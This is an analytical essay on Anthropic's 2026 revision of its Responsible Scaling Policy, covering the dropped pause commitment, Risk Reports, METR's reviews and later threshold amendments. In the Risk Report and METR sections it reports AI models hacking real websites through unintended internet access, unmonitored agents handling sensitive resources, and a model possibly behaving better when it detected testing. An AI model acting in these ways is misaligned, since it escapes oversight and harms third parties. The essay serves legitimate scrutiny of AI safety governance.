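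One of them, I.M.J. McInnis, objected to Karnofsky treating political will as something Anthropic must simply accept. In a comment that Mowshowitz also quotes, McInnis argued that Dario Amodei could help create that will by telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic's leaders have rarely been so direct. Williams and Freund reach a similar but milder conclusion in their GovAI analysis. They accept that the collective action problem is real, but they think that if only regulation can solve it, then by its own logic Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has.

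Anthropic has done some of this. It gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that campaigns for AI safeguards, according to CP24. A commenter who defended the company on LessWrong said it had also supported regulation and opposed a ban on state AI laws. When Anthropic cites other companies' models as part of its reason for going ahead in a high-risk situation, Version 3.0 also requires it to describe its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation.

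A critic in the same discussion replied that none of these measures would ever stop Anthropic from training a more powerful model. That is true of the measures so far, but the test is demanding, since lobbying can be worthwhile long before it produces a binding law. GovAI's complaint is fairer because it compares Anthropic's efforts with what Anthropic itself says the problem requires.

### What uncertain measurements can and can't justify

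A pause can reduce risk because Anthropic stops adding to the danger and because other people may take the danger more seriously. Poor measurements make it harder to alarm others, but they don't make Anthropic's own model any safer.

The two sides mostly offer competing guesses about whether a pause would have alerted others to the risks. Williams and Freund think it would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted others to act. Karnofsky thinks that in the political climate of early 2026 it would have made Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and helped its rivals raise money and recruit. He adds that a proposal for everyone to slow down is most credible when it comes from the company in the lead, so a company that had already fallen behind might find it harder to bring about a general slowdown.

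He thinks a lone pause could be right in some future circumstances, and he has a private document about what those might be. But he has little confidence that anyone could describe them in advance precisely enough to base a promise on them. Habryka urged him to publish the document.

Aysja argued that the grey zone calls for more caution, because if nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, no developer knows how to act safely. Anthropic had instead responded by removing its red lines. The objection is strong because the old burden of proof had already worked under this kind of uncertainty in May 2025, when the company turned on stronger protections without proof that it needed them.

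Chris Painter of METR told *TIME* he was worried that moving away from fixed thresholds might allow a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger slowly increases without any single moment that sets off an alarm. He also saw the rewrite as a sign that methods for assessing risk were not keeping up with the models, though he liked the plans for more public reporting.

Karnofsky's best evidence about measurement is his own experience at Anthropic. He knew that declaring a model past one of the higher thresholds could be "extremely damaging to the company", and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not think that Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements as a result. But a company that must pause if it admits a model is dangerous has a reason not to look hard for danger, and he expects Anthropic's staff to find it easier to be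 honest now that an admission no longer forces a pause.

Aysja replied that if the prospect of a pause tempts Anthropic to understate risks, it may not be able to govern itself at all. Karnofsky answered that people feel this kind of psychological pressure all the time, and that it doesn't prove anything is wrong with how a company is run. Both have a point. Dropping the commitment to pause probably does make the risk reports more honest, but it also means they no longer lead to the pause they were supposed to trigger. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and let an outsider decide when a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky thinks even external review, a much weaker practice, is too experimental to require yet, except for extremely capable models.

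### Could Anthropic have made a conditional promise?

"If your commitment is conditional on the actions of others, you should say that," Mowshowitz wrote. He thought stating the condition clearly from the start would have given other companies more reason to follow Anthropic and prevented the headlines about a broken pledge.

Anthropic had a model for such a promise in the escape clause that METR suggested in 2023. A company using the clause would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was doing so and that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic added a looser version of this exception in version 2.0.

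Version 2.2 already addressed the problem of the careless competitor, which weakens Anthropic's argument considerably. Its objection to unconditional promises works well against version 1.0, where the only exception was for an extreme emergency, but by 2026 the promise Anthropic was about to drop had a condition attached.

Williams and Freund set out three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and pause, keep the promise but use the exception when the time came, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last, partly because the exception depended on Anthropic's extra contribution to the risk being small. They think this would have given the company a constant incentive to say that its contribution was small, even when it wasn't.

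Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed the exception, and admits that this would not "obviously" have been wrong. He decided against it for two reasons:

- Staff would have had two incompatible plans, one based on what they could achieve and the other on what would make the risk very low.
- He doubted that using the exception would alarm anyone. Other companies would just learn that they could scrap such promises once they became inconvenient.

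His second point is awkward for him, because rival companies could learn the same lesson from the February rewrite. He thinks a principled revision sends a better message than a last-minute escape. It probably does, but rivals may find it hard to tell the two apart.

The most important change is that Anthropic can now carry on when it lacks information about its competitors, whereas before it had to stop. Neither reason explains this change, and Karnofsky discusses it only briefly. He fears that a promise to pause even without positive evidence about competitors could commit Anthropic to a very large sacrifice that nobody thinks is a good idea.

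The opposite mistake is also possible. Anthropic might carry on when its competitors would not have taken advantage of a pause. In the worked example, a pause lowers the total by 2 if the rival carries on as before and raises it by 1 if the rival speeds up. If those are the only possibilities, Anthropic should pause unless it thinks the rival is more than twice as likely to speed up as not. With other numbers, continuing could easily be the better choice. The collective action argument supports carrying on when a careless competitor is close behind, but it gives no general reason to prefer either course when Anthropic doesn't know whether one is.

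### What happens to later promises

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, objected that the whole point of a commitment is that people can rely on it when conditions are bad. His exchange with Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, is in Mowshowitz's post. Ó hÉigeartaigh said that Anthropic and its staff had used the old promise to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict rules.

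Thomas partly agreed. He wrote that Anthropic and many of its employees, himself included, had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, and that this was poor judgement and deserved criticism. But he thought the promise had played a smaller part in recruitment than earlier talk about not advancing the frontier of AI. He also denied that it had made regulation less likely. Anthropic had wanted to show that such rules could work, so that governments would adopt them. If the rules worked badly, it was better to discover that before they became law.

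A promise to pause is supposed to give Anthropic's staff a reason to finish the safeguards on time and to reassure competitors that they can slow down without losing to Anthropic.

The promise does seem to have worked inside the company, at least for a while. Karnofsky doubts that so many teams would have cooperated on protection against jailbreaks without the old policy. But he thinks most of the pressure came from a public goal that the leadership supported, and that the threat of a pause mattered less. He argues that people work harder towards an ambitious target they can reach than towards one they can't, just as a runner gets a better time by aiming for a personal best than for a world record.

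Security against states was always going to be extremely hard to achieve. Habryka says he told Anthropic employees for years that the company could not achieve it and would end up changing the requirement, and that almost all of them dismissed him. If his memory is right, Anthropic could have made much of its 2026 case when it made the promise. That supports its argument that the promise was bad, but it is embarrassing for a company that asks people to trust its judgement about risk.

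The effect on competitors is harder to measure. Mowshowitz fears that Anthropic has made others less willing to make sacrifices for safety and has encouraged those who never wanted to make any. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies with safety policies, many modelled on the RSP, and think that some may use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own without adding the new reports. Karnofsky thinks the change loses little, because he doesn't believe that any leading developer would have paused for long under a policy like this.

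Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, wrote that every AI company he could recall had gone back on its promises of expensive safety measures when they came due. Mowshowitz no longer accepts the word "committed" from Anthropic and suggests "intending" instead. He also said he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself.

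Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in the complaints but had seen few specifics. He asked for more detail about who had promised what, and who had made important decisions because of those promises. That is a reasonable request, although someone who took a job or dropped a campaign because of a private conversation may have no record of it.

Lost trust is also a problem for Anthropic's own argument. If the danger comes from companies that cannot rely on one another to slow down, the solution is an agreement that each company believes the others will keep. Anthropic made that harder by dropping its best-known promise shortly before it expected the promise to become burdensome. Leaving the promise in place and then breaking it might have done more damage, but Anthropic should still have counted the loss of trust as a drawback of the change. It did not mention this drawback in its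 announcement or in the introduction to version 3.0.

### Other explanations for the change

Some people think Anthropic had motives it did not state. They usually mention the Pentagon, the company's need for investment, or commercial competition.

On the day Anthropic published version 3.0, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until that Friday to loosen the company's restrictions on military use or risk losing a $200 million contract and being put on what amounted to a government blacklist. Gizmodo's *Anthropic rolls back safety protocols* found it hard not to connect the two events, although Anthropic had told the *Wall Street Journal* that they were unrelated. *Anthropic softens safety rules to compete while risking blacklist to fight Pentagon* also reported the denial. CP24 wrote that any link was "not clear".

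Most of the evidence beyond the timing counts against a link between the change and Hegseth's demands. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025. Thomas says that Anthropic staff had access to early discussions of something like it from January 2025, and that drafts close to the final version had circulated widely for at least three months. Anthropic was refusing to let the military use Claude for AI-controlled weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Neither restriction was in the RSP, so giving up the pause commitment would not have met Hegseth's demands, and Anthropic kept both restrictions.

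Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging technologies, also doubted that military pressure was the cause. In a CNN interview, also titled *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, he attributed the change to Anthropic's confidence in its product.

It is less clear why Anthropic published the new policy when it did. Mowshowitz says he has confirmation that the board approved it only "very recently", so the dispute could have affected the timing, but there is no public evidence that it did.

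**Investment.** Anthropic had recently reached a valuation of $380 billion, and it sold shares to the public nine months later. A promise to stop work for years would worry many investors, but nobody has produced a document or witness showing that investors asked for the change. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought Anthropic might have used the old promise to attract investors who cared about safety, but he said he could not confirm it. Thomas declined to discuss internal fundraising considerations.

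The evidence of a personal conflict of interest is better. A commenter under Karnofsky's post pointed out that a public offering would make Amodei a billionaire, and that Karnofsky would benefit through his wife. This is a good reason to examine their arguments closely, but it can't show that the arguments are wrong. Another commenter noted that people at Anthropic have pledged to give away much of their wealth, so they could have charitable reasons for wanting the company to succeed. The commenter worried that these reasons might also bias their thinking.

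**Competition.** Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, called the rewrite "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business". She thinks Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself and dropped it when it stopped being useful. She offers no inside evidence, and she had long criticized the RSP for focusing on future catastrophes instead of the harm AI does now.

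CP24 reported that Anthropic said in its announcement that the old policy could hinder its ability to compete. Anthropic did not write that, and it mentioned competitiveness in the announcement only when discussing government policy.

Even so, competition is the best supported of the three explanations, because Anthropic's own people describe it. Kaplan talked about rivals "blazing ahead" and said Anthropic would probably lose its relevance if it stopped. Karnofsky wrote that the company should balance risk reduction against business needs, and would not be competitive if it gave those needs almost no weight.

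They say that Anthropic needs to stay competitive to make AI safer. Khlaaf thinks it wants to stay competitive for its own sake. Anthropic would be expected to drop a promise to pause alone under either account, so the fact that it did doesn't show which is right. Cases where safety and business interests conflict are more informative. A company that cared only about business would have little reason to promise a delay when it was clearly ahead, and Anthropic still makes that promise for its most capable models. But it also chose to carry on whenever it can't tell what its competitors are doing. That is the more profitable choice, and Anthropic has done little to justify it on safety grounds.

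## What replaced the old commitments, and how has it worked in practice?

Version 3.0 of the RSP added a public list of safety goals with target dates, regular risk reports, and outside reviews of those reports. In 2026 Anthropic met most of the goals that came due and published two full Risk Reports, in which it admitted failures that outsiders would have struggled to discover. The evaluator METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in three of its reviews but found some of the supporting arguments weak, and none of these findings obliged Anthropic to stop anything.

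### What each instrument promises

The terms below come from version 3.0. Anthropic has since amended some of the rules on redaction and review.

| | Frontier Safety Roadmap | Risk Report | External review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm promise | Keep a public list of goals and say whether Anthropic met them | Assess the risks and the case for continuing, every three to six months | Get one if a report covers a "highly capable" model and its redactions hide important evidence |
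| Only a goal | The goals themselves and their dates | Keeping redactions to a minimum | Getting every report reviewed, and finishing the review before the board sees the report |
| What Anthropic may withhold | Sensitive details | Anything sensitive for reasons of law, intellectual property, public safety or privacy, among others | From the reviewer, only what its legal position requires; from the public, confidential information |
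| If the finding is bad | Anthropic discusses the missed goal in its next Risk Report | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to continue | The reviewer can publish criticism, and Anthropic can go ahead anyway |

Anthropic describes the Roadmap as a "forcing function" for safety work that needs several departments to cooperate and may conflict with commercial priorities. Anthropic can change the Roadmap's goals, but says it will try not to make a goal easier just because the company cannot meet it.

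In a Risk Report, Anthropic has to say when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. The rule is useful because a company could otherwise call its risk low by comparing itself with a reckless industry.

Anthropic chooses its own reviewers after consulting its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers must not be relatives, partners or housemates of Anthropic staff. The reviewers have to judge the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions.

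External review is required only when a model meets the threshold for automated research. The warning in Anthropic's share prospectus implies that the company had not declared that any model met that threshold by autumn 2026, so the reviews it obtained before then were voluntary.

### The Roadmap's first eight months

Anthropic set its first goals on 19 February 2026. The table combines Anthropic's Roadmap, as updated on 19 October, with its *Previous goals*, an archive of goals it has completed, changed or dropped.

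| Goal | Target date | Result by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three "moonshot" security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Met, with two projects |
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March; Anthropic decided against a follow-up goal |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Anthropic recorded it as met on 8 July |
| First moonshot: study the cost of working under extreme security | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
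| Second moonshot: build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside bug hunters do | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |
| Propose how governments can support embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | New goal |
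| Automate investigations of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Move towards "eyes on everything" in AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Propose policies on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | New goal |
| Make a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open; Anthropic added to the list in October |

The jailbreak goal is the clearest success. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of reaching it, but did so almost three months early. It compared an automated system with the people who had entered its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find weaknesses. The comparison used eight questions on each of three generations of Anthropic's biological weapons filters. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 cases and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties ran for weeks or months.

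There are two reasons for caution. The original goal covered both chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic describes testing only its biological filters. Anthropic also assessed its own work, and in October it had not yet published the detailed account it was planning.

Anthropic did less well on its goal about Claude's Constitution. It had intended to test its alignment arguments thoroughly, partly by checking whether its methods could detect models it had deliberately made misaligned. It did some of this, "though not as extensively as we had intended". It also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data against the Constitution, because the checks found nothing that its other reviews missed.

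Dropping a redundant check is reasonable, but retiring the whole goal while the testing was unfinished is harder to justify, since Anthropic could have set a new date for the rest. Alignment, one of the Roadmap's four subject areas, now has no dated goal of its own. Anthropic says it is reconsidering which goals work best there.

Anthropic had already loosened this goal in July, though it called the change a clarification. It originally planned to update the public Constitution within 90 days of a relevant internal change. The 90 days now start when it deploys a model trained on the new text, which could be much later.

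Anthropic was more open about the delay to the first moonshot. Ten days before the deadline, it announced a delay of four and a half months so that staff could work on broader security improvements. It also said early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks would be practical in the next one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". A company trying only to look good would probably not have volunteered that doubt.

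A bigger problem is that, under the Roadmap, a model may arrive before its safeguards are ready. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027", but its broadest security goal isn't due until July of that year. It expects to have met "most" of its goals by the time such systems arrive. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to have the required safeguards in place before using such a model.

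The planned framework on the pace of AI development addresses this problem, but only through governments. Anthropic's existing proposals focus on stopping the deployment of dangerous systems. It now thinks policymakers may also need to address the speed of development, because automated AI research could outpace safety work or regulation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that Anthropic can also meet the goal by explaining why it decided not to publish a framework.

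### The Risk Reports of 2026

Anthropic published four documents of this kind between February and August. The first, a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, came out on 11 February, before version 3.0 took effect. The first full Risk Report followed later that month. The *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an interim paper on a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, came out in April, and the second full report on 14 August.

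In the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company rated four threats:

- sabotage by a model: "very low but not negligible"
- automated research: "very low"
- known kinds of chemical and biological weapon: "very low but not negligible"
- new kinds of chemical and biological weapon: low, "but with substantial uncertainty"

Anthropic concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because continuing kept it in a position to do potentially beneficial things, such as making safety practices more practical and informing the world about AI. The benefits therefore depend largely on how much good Anthropic does by staying at the frontier, which the MisAnthropic Statement disputes.

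The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covered events up to 15 July, raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, the new name for the sabotage threat, from very low to low. The rating for automated research had also risen from very low to low since the first report in February, although the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says it "stays" at low.

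The rating for known weapons got worse too, because of a mistake. The February report listed biological weapons filters among Anthropic's main protections, but the filters did not run on 133 million chats with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August and revised its February verdict.

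This episode is evidence both for and against the new system. The February report described the safeguards incorrectly, and Anthropic's internal reviewers evidently did not catch the error. But version 3.0 requires Anthropic to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described, and Anthropic reported this one six months later.

The August report also revealed "Model 2", a system stronger than anything Anthropic sold, which the company had no plans to release. Anthropic was less confident about this model than in its earlier assessments because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

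Mowshowitz had doubted the value of Risk Reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he wrote that he had been wrong, because Anthropic was revealing a lot that it didn't have to, "some of it rather alarming". It disclosed that in one case it had let unrestricted AI agents work with sensitive resources while nobody monitored them, and that in another it had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. He thought better of the company overall, because he would have expected mistakes at least as bad and would not have expected it to admit to all of them.

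Mowshowitz agreed with the rating of low but was less impressed by the reasoning. Anthropic lists eight ways in which a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe and argues that each is unlikely or that Anthropic would probably limit the damage. Mowshowitz replied that ruling out eight foreseen dangers does little to rule out unforeseen ones. He also questioned whether Anthropic would notice a model behaving badly. In one evaluation, its models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when trouble at OpenAI led it to review its records.

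His other complaint is about the thresholds, some of which Anthropic had reworded since February. He says he takes the documents "seriously" but no longer "literally". He now expects any leading developer to alter a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act if a model seems dangerous without crossing one.

### What METR agreed with and questioned

METR published five assessments of Anthropic between March and November 2026. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR mainly worried that the model might have behaved better because it could tell it was being tested. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

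The May review was harsher. METR (2026) examined the February Risk Report's section on automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people inside the company used the model. METR criticised the small sample and coarse questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get reliable answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and its argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it could do all of it.

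METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public sign that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field. Anthropic planned to correct the report, but after seeing the changes, METR repeated its verdict in its updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

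METR's March conclusion had a similar basis. METR said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer can sensibly use that evidence, but Anthropic did not have it when deciding to release the model.

The next review, in October, covered the August report's section on misalignment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as "relatively lightweight" because the reviewers relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any passage but did neither, and the reviewers say its feedback did not change their conclusions. Version 3.0 describes a full review process in which reviewers are free to publish anything that isn't confidential. The veto fell short of that standard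 even though Anthropic didn't use it, but it broke no rule because the full process was not compulsory.

METR published two more assessments on 5 November, this time with much greater access. In the first, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

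Doubts like METR's could have been enough to require stronger protections under version 2.2's burden of proof. Version 3.0 leaves the decision to the company, though METR's doubts may influence its judgement.

The second November assessment was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

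The reason for the redactions is believable, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research would help anyone trying to do the same. It also means that the evidence will tend to become more secret as it becomes more important. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but readers still can't settle the question for themselves. METR said that much of the redacted material was open to several interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure what to make of it.

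### METR inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access so that they could check whether Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments and report incidents. On 15 October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun with a team from METR. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. The company explained that it wanted to be publicly accountable, but that some of the relevant information was commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors.

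EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have desks and company equipment at Anthropic and can use much the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, which is an improvement on the October review, when Anthropic had a veto. Anthropic can still require redactions in categories agreed in advance, and it decides whether a passage belongs in one of them. The November redactions show how much it can still keep from the public.

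Apollo Research, another evaluator, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this kind of access matters because testing a nearly finished model reveals too little. A model might do harm inside the company long before release, and much of the danger depends on the company's own procedures, which an outsider testing the model never sees. Apollo has an interest in the idea because it has been preparing to do such work itself, but the argument is sound.

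SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, doubts that access will achieve much. A month before the METR team arrived, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, that it has too few people, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. On the first point, Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgment that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some of them.

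Version 3.0's rules on relatives and housemates would exclude the closest of these ties, though not ordinary friendships. METR's record also suggests that it is willing to criticise the company, as it did in May. The objection about authority is more serious. Anthropic likens the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside banks. But a bank cannot remove its examiners, and the regulator can order it to change its practices. METR cannot insist on staying at Anthropic or order it to change anything, so even if METR learned nearly everything about a dangerous model, it could only write about what it found.

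### Does a duty to publish constrain a company as much as a duty to stop?

One argument in favour of the new system is that it is used regularly. Anthropic is not known to have paused under the old commitment between 2023 and early 2026. The duty to publish applied within months of the rewrite and will apply again at least twice a year, whether or not a model is near a threshold. It also covers mundane failures, such as the oversight that led to the 133 million unfiltered chats. A rule about pausing at the next threshold would not have revealed them.

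Publishing an argument also lets others find its faults. METR found the miscounted survey answer, and Anthropic revised both its sabotage report and its February Risk Report during the reviews. If Karnofsky is right that the threat of a pause tempted staff to play down their models' abilities, Anthropic may also be more candid in these reports than it would have been under the old policy.

However, most of these benefits did not require Anthropic to give up the pause commitment. A company can publish Risk Reports, invite METR in and still promise to stop if it cannot make its models safe. Only greater candour among staff depends on dropping that promise, and outsiders have no good way to measure it.

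The argument against relying on publication is that a bad report has no automatic consequences. During 2026, Anthropic raised its own risk ratings, and METR found one of the company's arguments inadequate and later thought that some models might have passed an early warning threshold. Version 3.0 did not require Anthropic to delay a model for any of these reasons.

The reports also arrive late. METR published its criticism of the case for Opus 4.6 on 8 May, a month after Anthropic wrote its risk update on the much stronger Mythos Preview. Its November review covered models as they stood on 15 July, 16 weeks earlier. These reviews mostly judge decisions the company has already made, unlike a duty to stop, which applies before it acts.

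Publication therefore has to work through the reactions of customers, employees, investors, governments and others. The first test was discouraging, because Anthropic's share offering set a record three months after the company reported that its risks had risen. This is weak evidence, since Anthropic still rated the risks as low, but it suggests that modestly bad news in a 186-page report will not deter investors.

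A defender of the new policy could reply that the old duty to stop was never as strong as it looked, because the board removed it before it became hard to keep. That is a fair comparison of the two policies in practice. But the old policy did lead to the ASL-3 protections of May 2025, which Anthropic itself counted as a success when it announced version 3.0.

The new system has no equally clear example yet. Under it, Anthropic has changed documents and disclosed serious mistakes. Except possibly for the pause on releases in November 2026, it is hard to find a case where a Risk Report changed how Anthropic trained or released a model. Anthropic kept Model 2 for internal use, but Mowshowitz could think of several reasons for that, including that the company may have built it for specialised internal work.

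Publication is probably better than a pause commitment at exposing everyday failures and weak arguments. The pause commitment was for the rarer case where Anthropic wants to go ahead but cannot show that doing so is safe. In that case, a duty to explain the decision constrains the company much less than a duty to wait.

Anthropic could have combined the two by promising not to release its most capable models until an outside reviewer found the safety argument adequate. In version 3.0, it says only that it will try to have full reviews finished before the board and the LTBT consider a report, and that it may require this later. If a rule against release without that approval had applied to Opus 4.6, the February argument about automated research would have failed METR's review.

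## What does the current policy bind Anthropic to, and who can enforce it?

Version 3.4 of the RSP, which took effect on 8 July 2026, was in force when the MisAnthropic Statement appeared. It unconditionally commits Anthropic to keeping its ASL-3 protections and publishing regular reports on the risks from its models. Nobody outside the company can enforce the RSP directly. California can fine Anthropic for breaking a separate safety framework, and shareholders can sue if the company misled them, but Anthropic's board can rewrite the RSP at any time.

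### Four amendments in just over three months

Anthropic amended version 3.0 four times between 2 April and 8 July 2026. Version 3.4 was still the latest when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December.

| Version | Subject | Before | After | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (2 April) | Threshold for automated research | Two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year | Double the rate of progress expected without much help from AI | Partly clarified, partly changed |
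| 3.1 | Freedom to pause | Implied | Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it | Clarified |
| 3.2 (29 April) | Choice of external reviewers | Anthropic consults the LTBT | The LTBT must approve | Tightened |
| 3.2 | Requests for external review | The LTBT has no formal power | The LTBT can require a review | Tightened |
| 3.3 (26 May) | Threshold for novel weapons | Significant help with weapons far worse than COVID-19 | Replacing a scarce expert on weapons at least as bad as COVID-19 | Mixed |
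| 3.4 (8 July) | Threshold for automated research | Double the expected rate | Double both the expected rate and the fastest past rate | Loosened |
| 3.4 | Period a Risk Report covers | Includes very recent developments | May stop 30 days before publication | Loosened slightly |
| 3.4 | Staff who see the complete report | Everyone with regular clearance | At least 200 people | Loosened |
| 3.4 | Redactions | No duty to reveal them | Anthropic must disclose each one | Tightened |
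| 3.4 | Splitting a review among outsiders | Unclear | Allowed | Clarified in Anthropic's favour |

Anthropic gave much better notice of these amendments than of the February rewrite. It published a redline with each new version and described the changes in the changelog. The August Risk Report also has a section on them.

Anthropic gave the weakest notice for version 3.1. On its policy page, it described "two minor updates" that it said did not significantly change the policy's substance, but in the changelog it acknowledged that the new threshold for automated research involved "some substantive changes".

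### Weapons, reviews and reports

The revised weapons threshold is stricter in one way and looser in another. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), as in version 3.0, the threshold applied only to weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Since version 3.3, damage comparable to COVID-19 has been enough, but the model must now be able to replace the rare human expertise that is the main barrier to developing such weapons.

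Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. To cross the new threshold, a model would have to take this team from designing a weapon to using it, in a case where the team would otherwise need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists. A model that made the team much faster but could not replace the specialist might have crossed the old threshold, but would not cross the new one. Anthropic said in its notice only that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern", so readers had to compare the old and new texts to find this difference.

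Anthropic makes the comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so a model can meet the threshold even if competitors have since released equally dangerous ones.

Version 3.2 gave the LTBT the power to reject Anthropic's choice of reviewer and to demand a review of any Risk Report, or part of one, even if no model has reached the threshold for automated research. This closes some of the gap left by version 3.0, under which most reviews were voluntary. However, the trust can ask for a private review, in which case the public might never see the result.

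The changes to reporting in version 3.4 mostly give Anthropic more flexibility. Anthropic used all of the new 30-day allowance for its August report. That is a reasonable time to write a long document, but a company can train or start using an important model in a month.

Anthropic said it restricted access to the complete report because some information was too sensitive to share with everyone in a growing company. Other staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions. The restriction partly reverses one of the improvements in version 3.0.

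Letting several outsiders review different sections makes it easier to find people with the right expertise, but it also means that no reviewer is required to read the whole argument. A specialist in model behaviour might accept that security measures keep a dangerous tendency under control, while someone reviewing a different section considers those measures weak.

### The threshold for automated research

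Anthropic's two promises to delay apply only to models that cross this threshold, so making it harder to cross also narrows those promises.

The wording in version 3.0 could have meant either that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the first meaning, which is more demanding because doubling research work doesn't necessarily double the results. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

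Since version 3.1, there have been two ways to meet the threshold:

- Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
- Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the normal rate, and automation is plausibly responsible for much of the increase.

Before version 3.4, Anthropic compared the pace of progress only with what it would expect if AI were not contributing much to research. Now progress must also be twice as fast as the best sustained pace Anthropic has seen without such help, over at least three generations of models.

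Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best past pace was a ninefold gain each year. Progress then becomes harder, so the yearly gain would fall to threefold without AI's help but stays at ninefold with it. Under version 3.1, this counts as double the normal rate, because a ninefold gain equals two threefold gains (3 × 3). It doesn't count under version 3.4, which would require an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

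Anthropic also raised the standard for what the trend must imply. Version 3.1 required only that continued progress "could lead to" even greater acceleration, while version 3.4 requires that this seem "likely".

Anthropic explained in the changelog that it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. If other obstacles cancel out the help from AI, progress may continue at the same pace. That argument is sensible if runaway progress is the only concern.

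It is less convincing as a rule about security. At this threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers protect their models from theft by leading states. In the invented example, a stolen model would still triple the yearly gain of a developer in the same position, and a hostile state would benefit just as much whether or not Anthropic's overall progress was speeding up.

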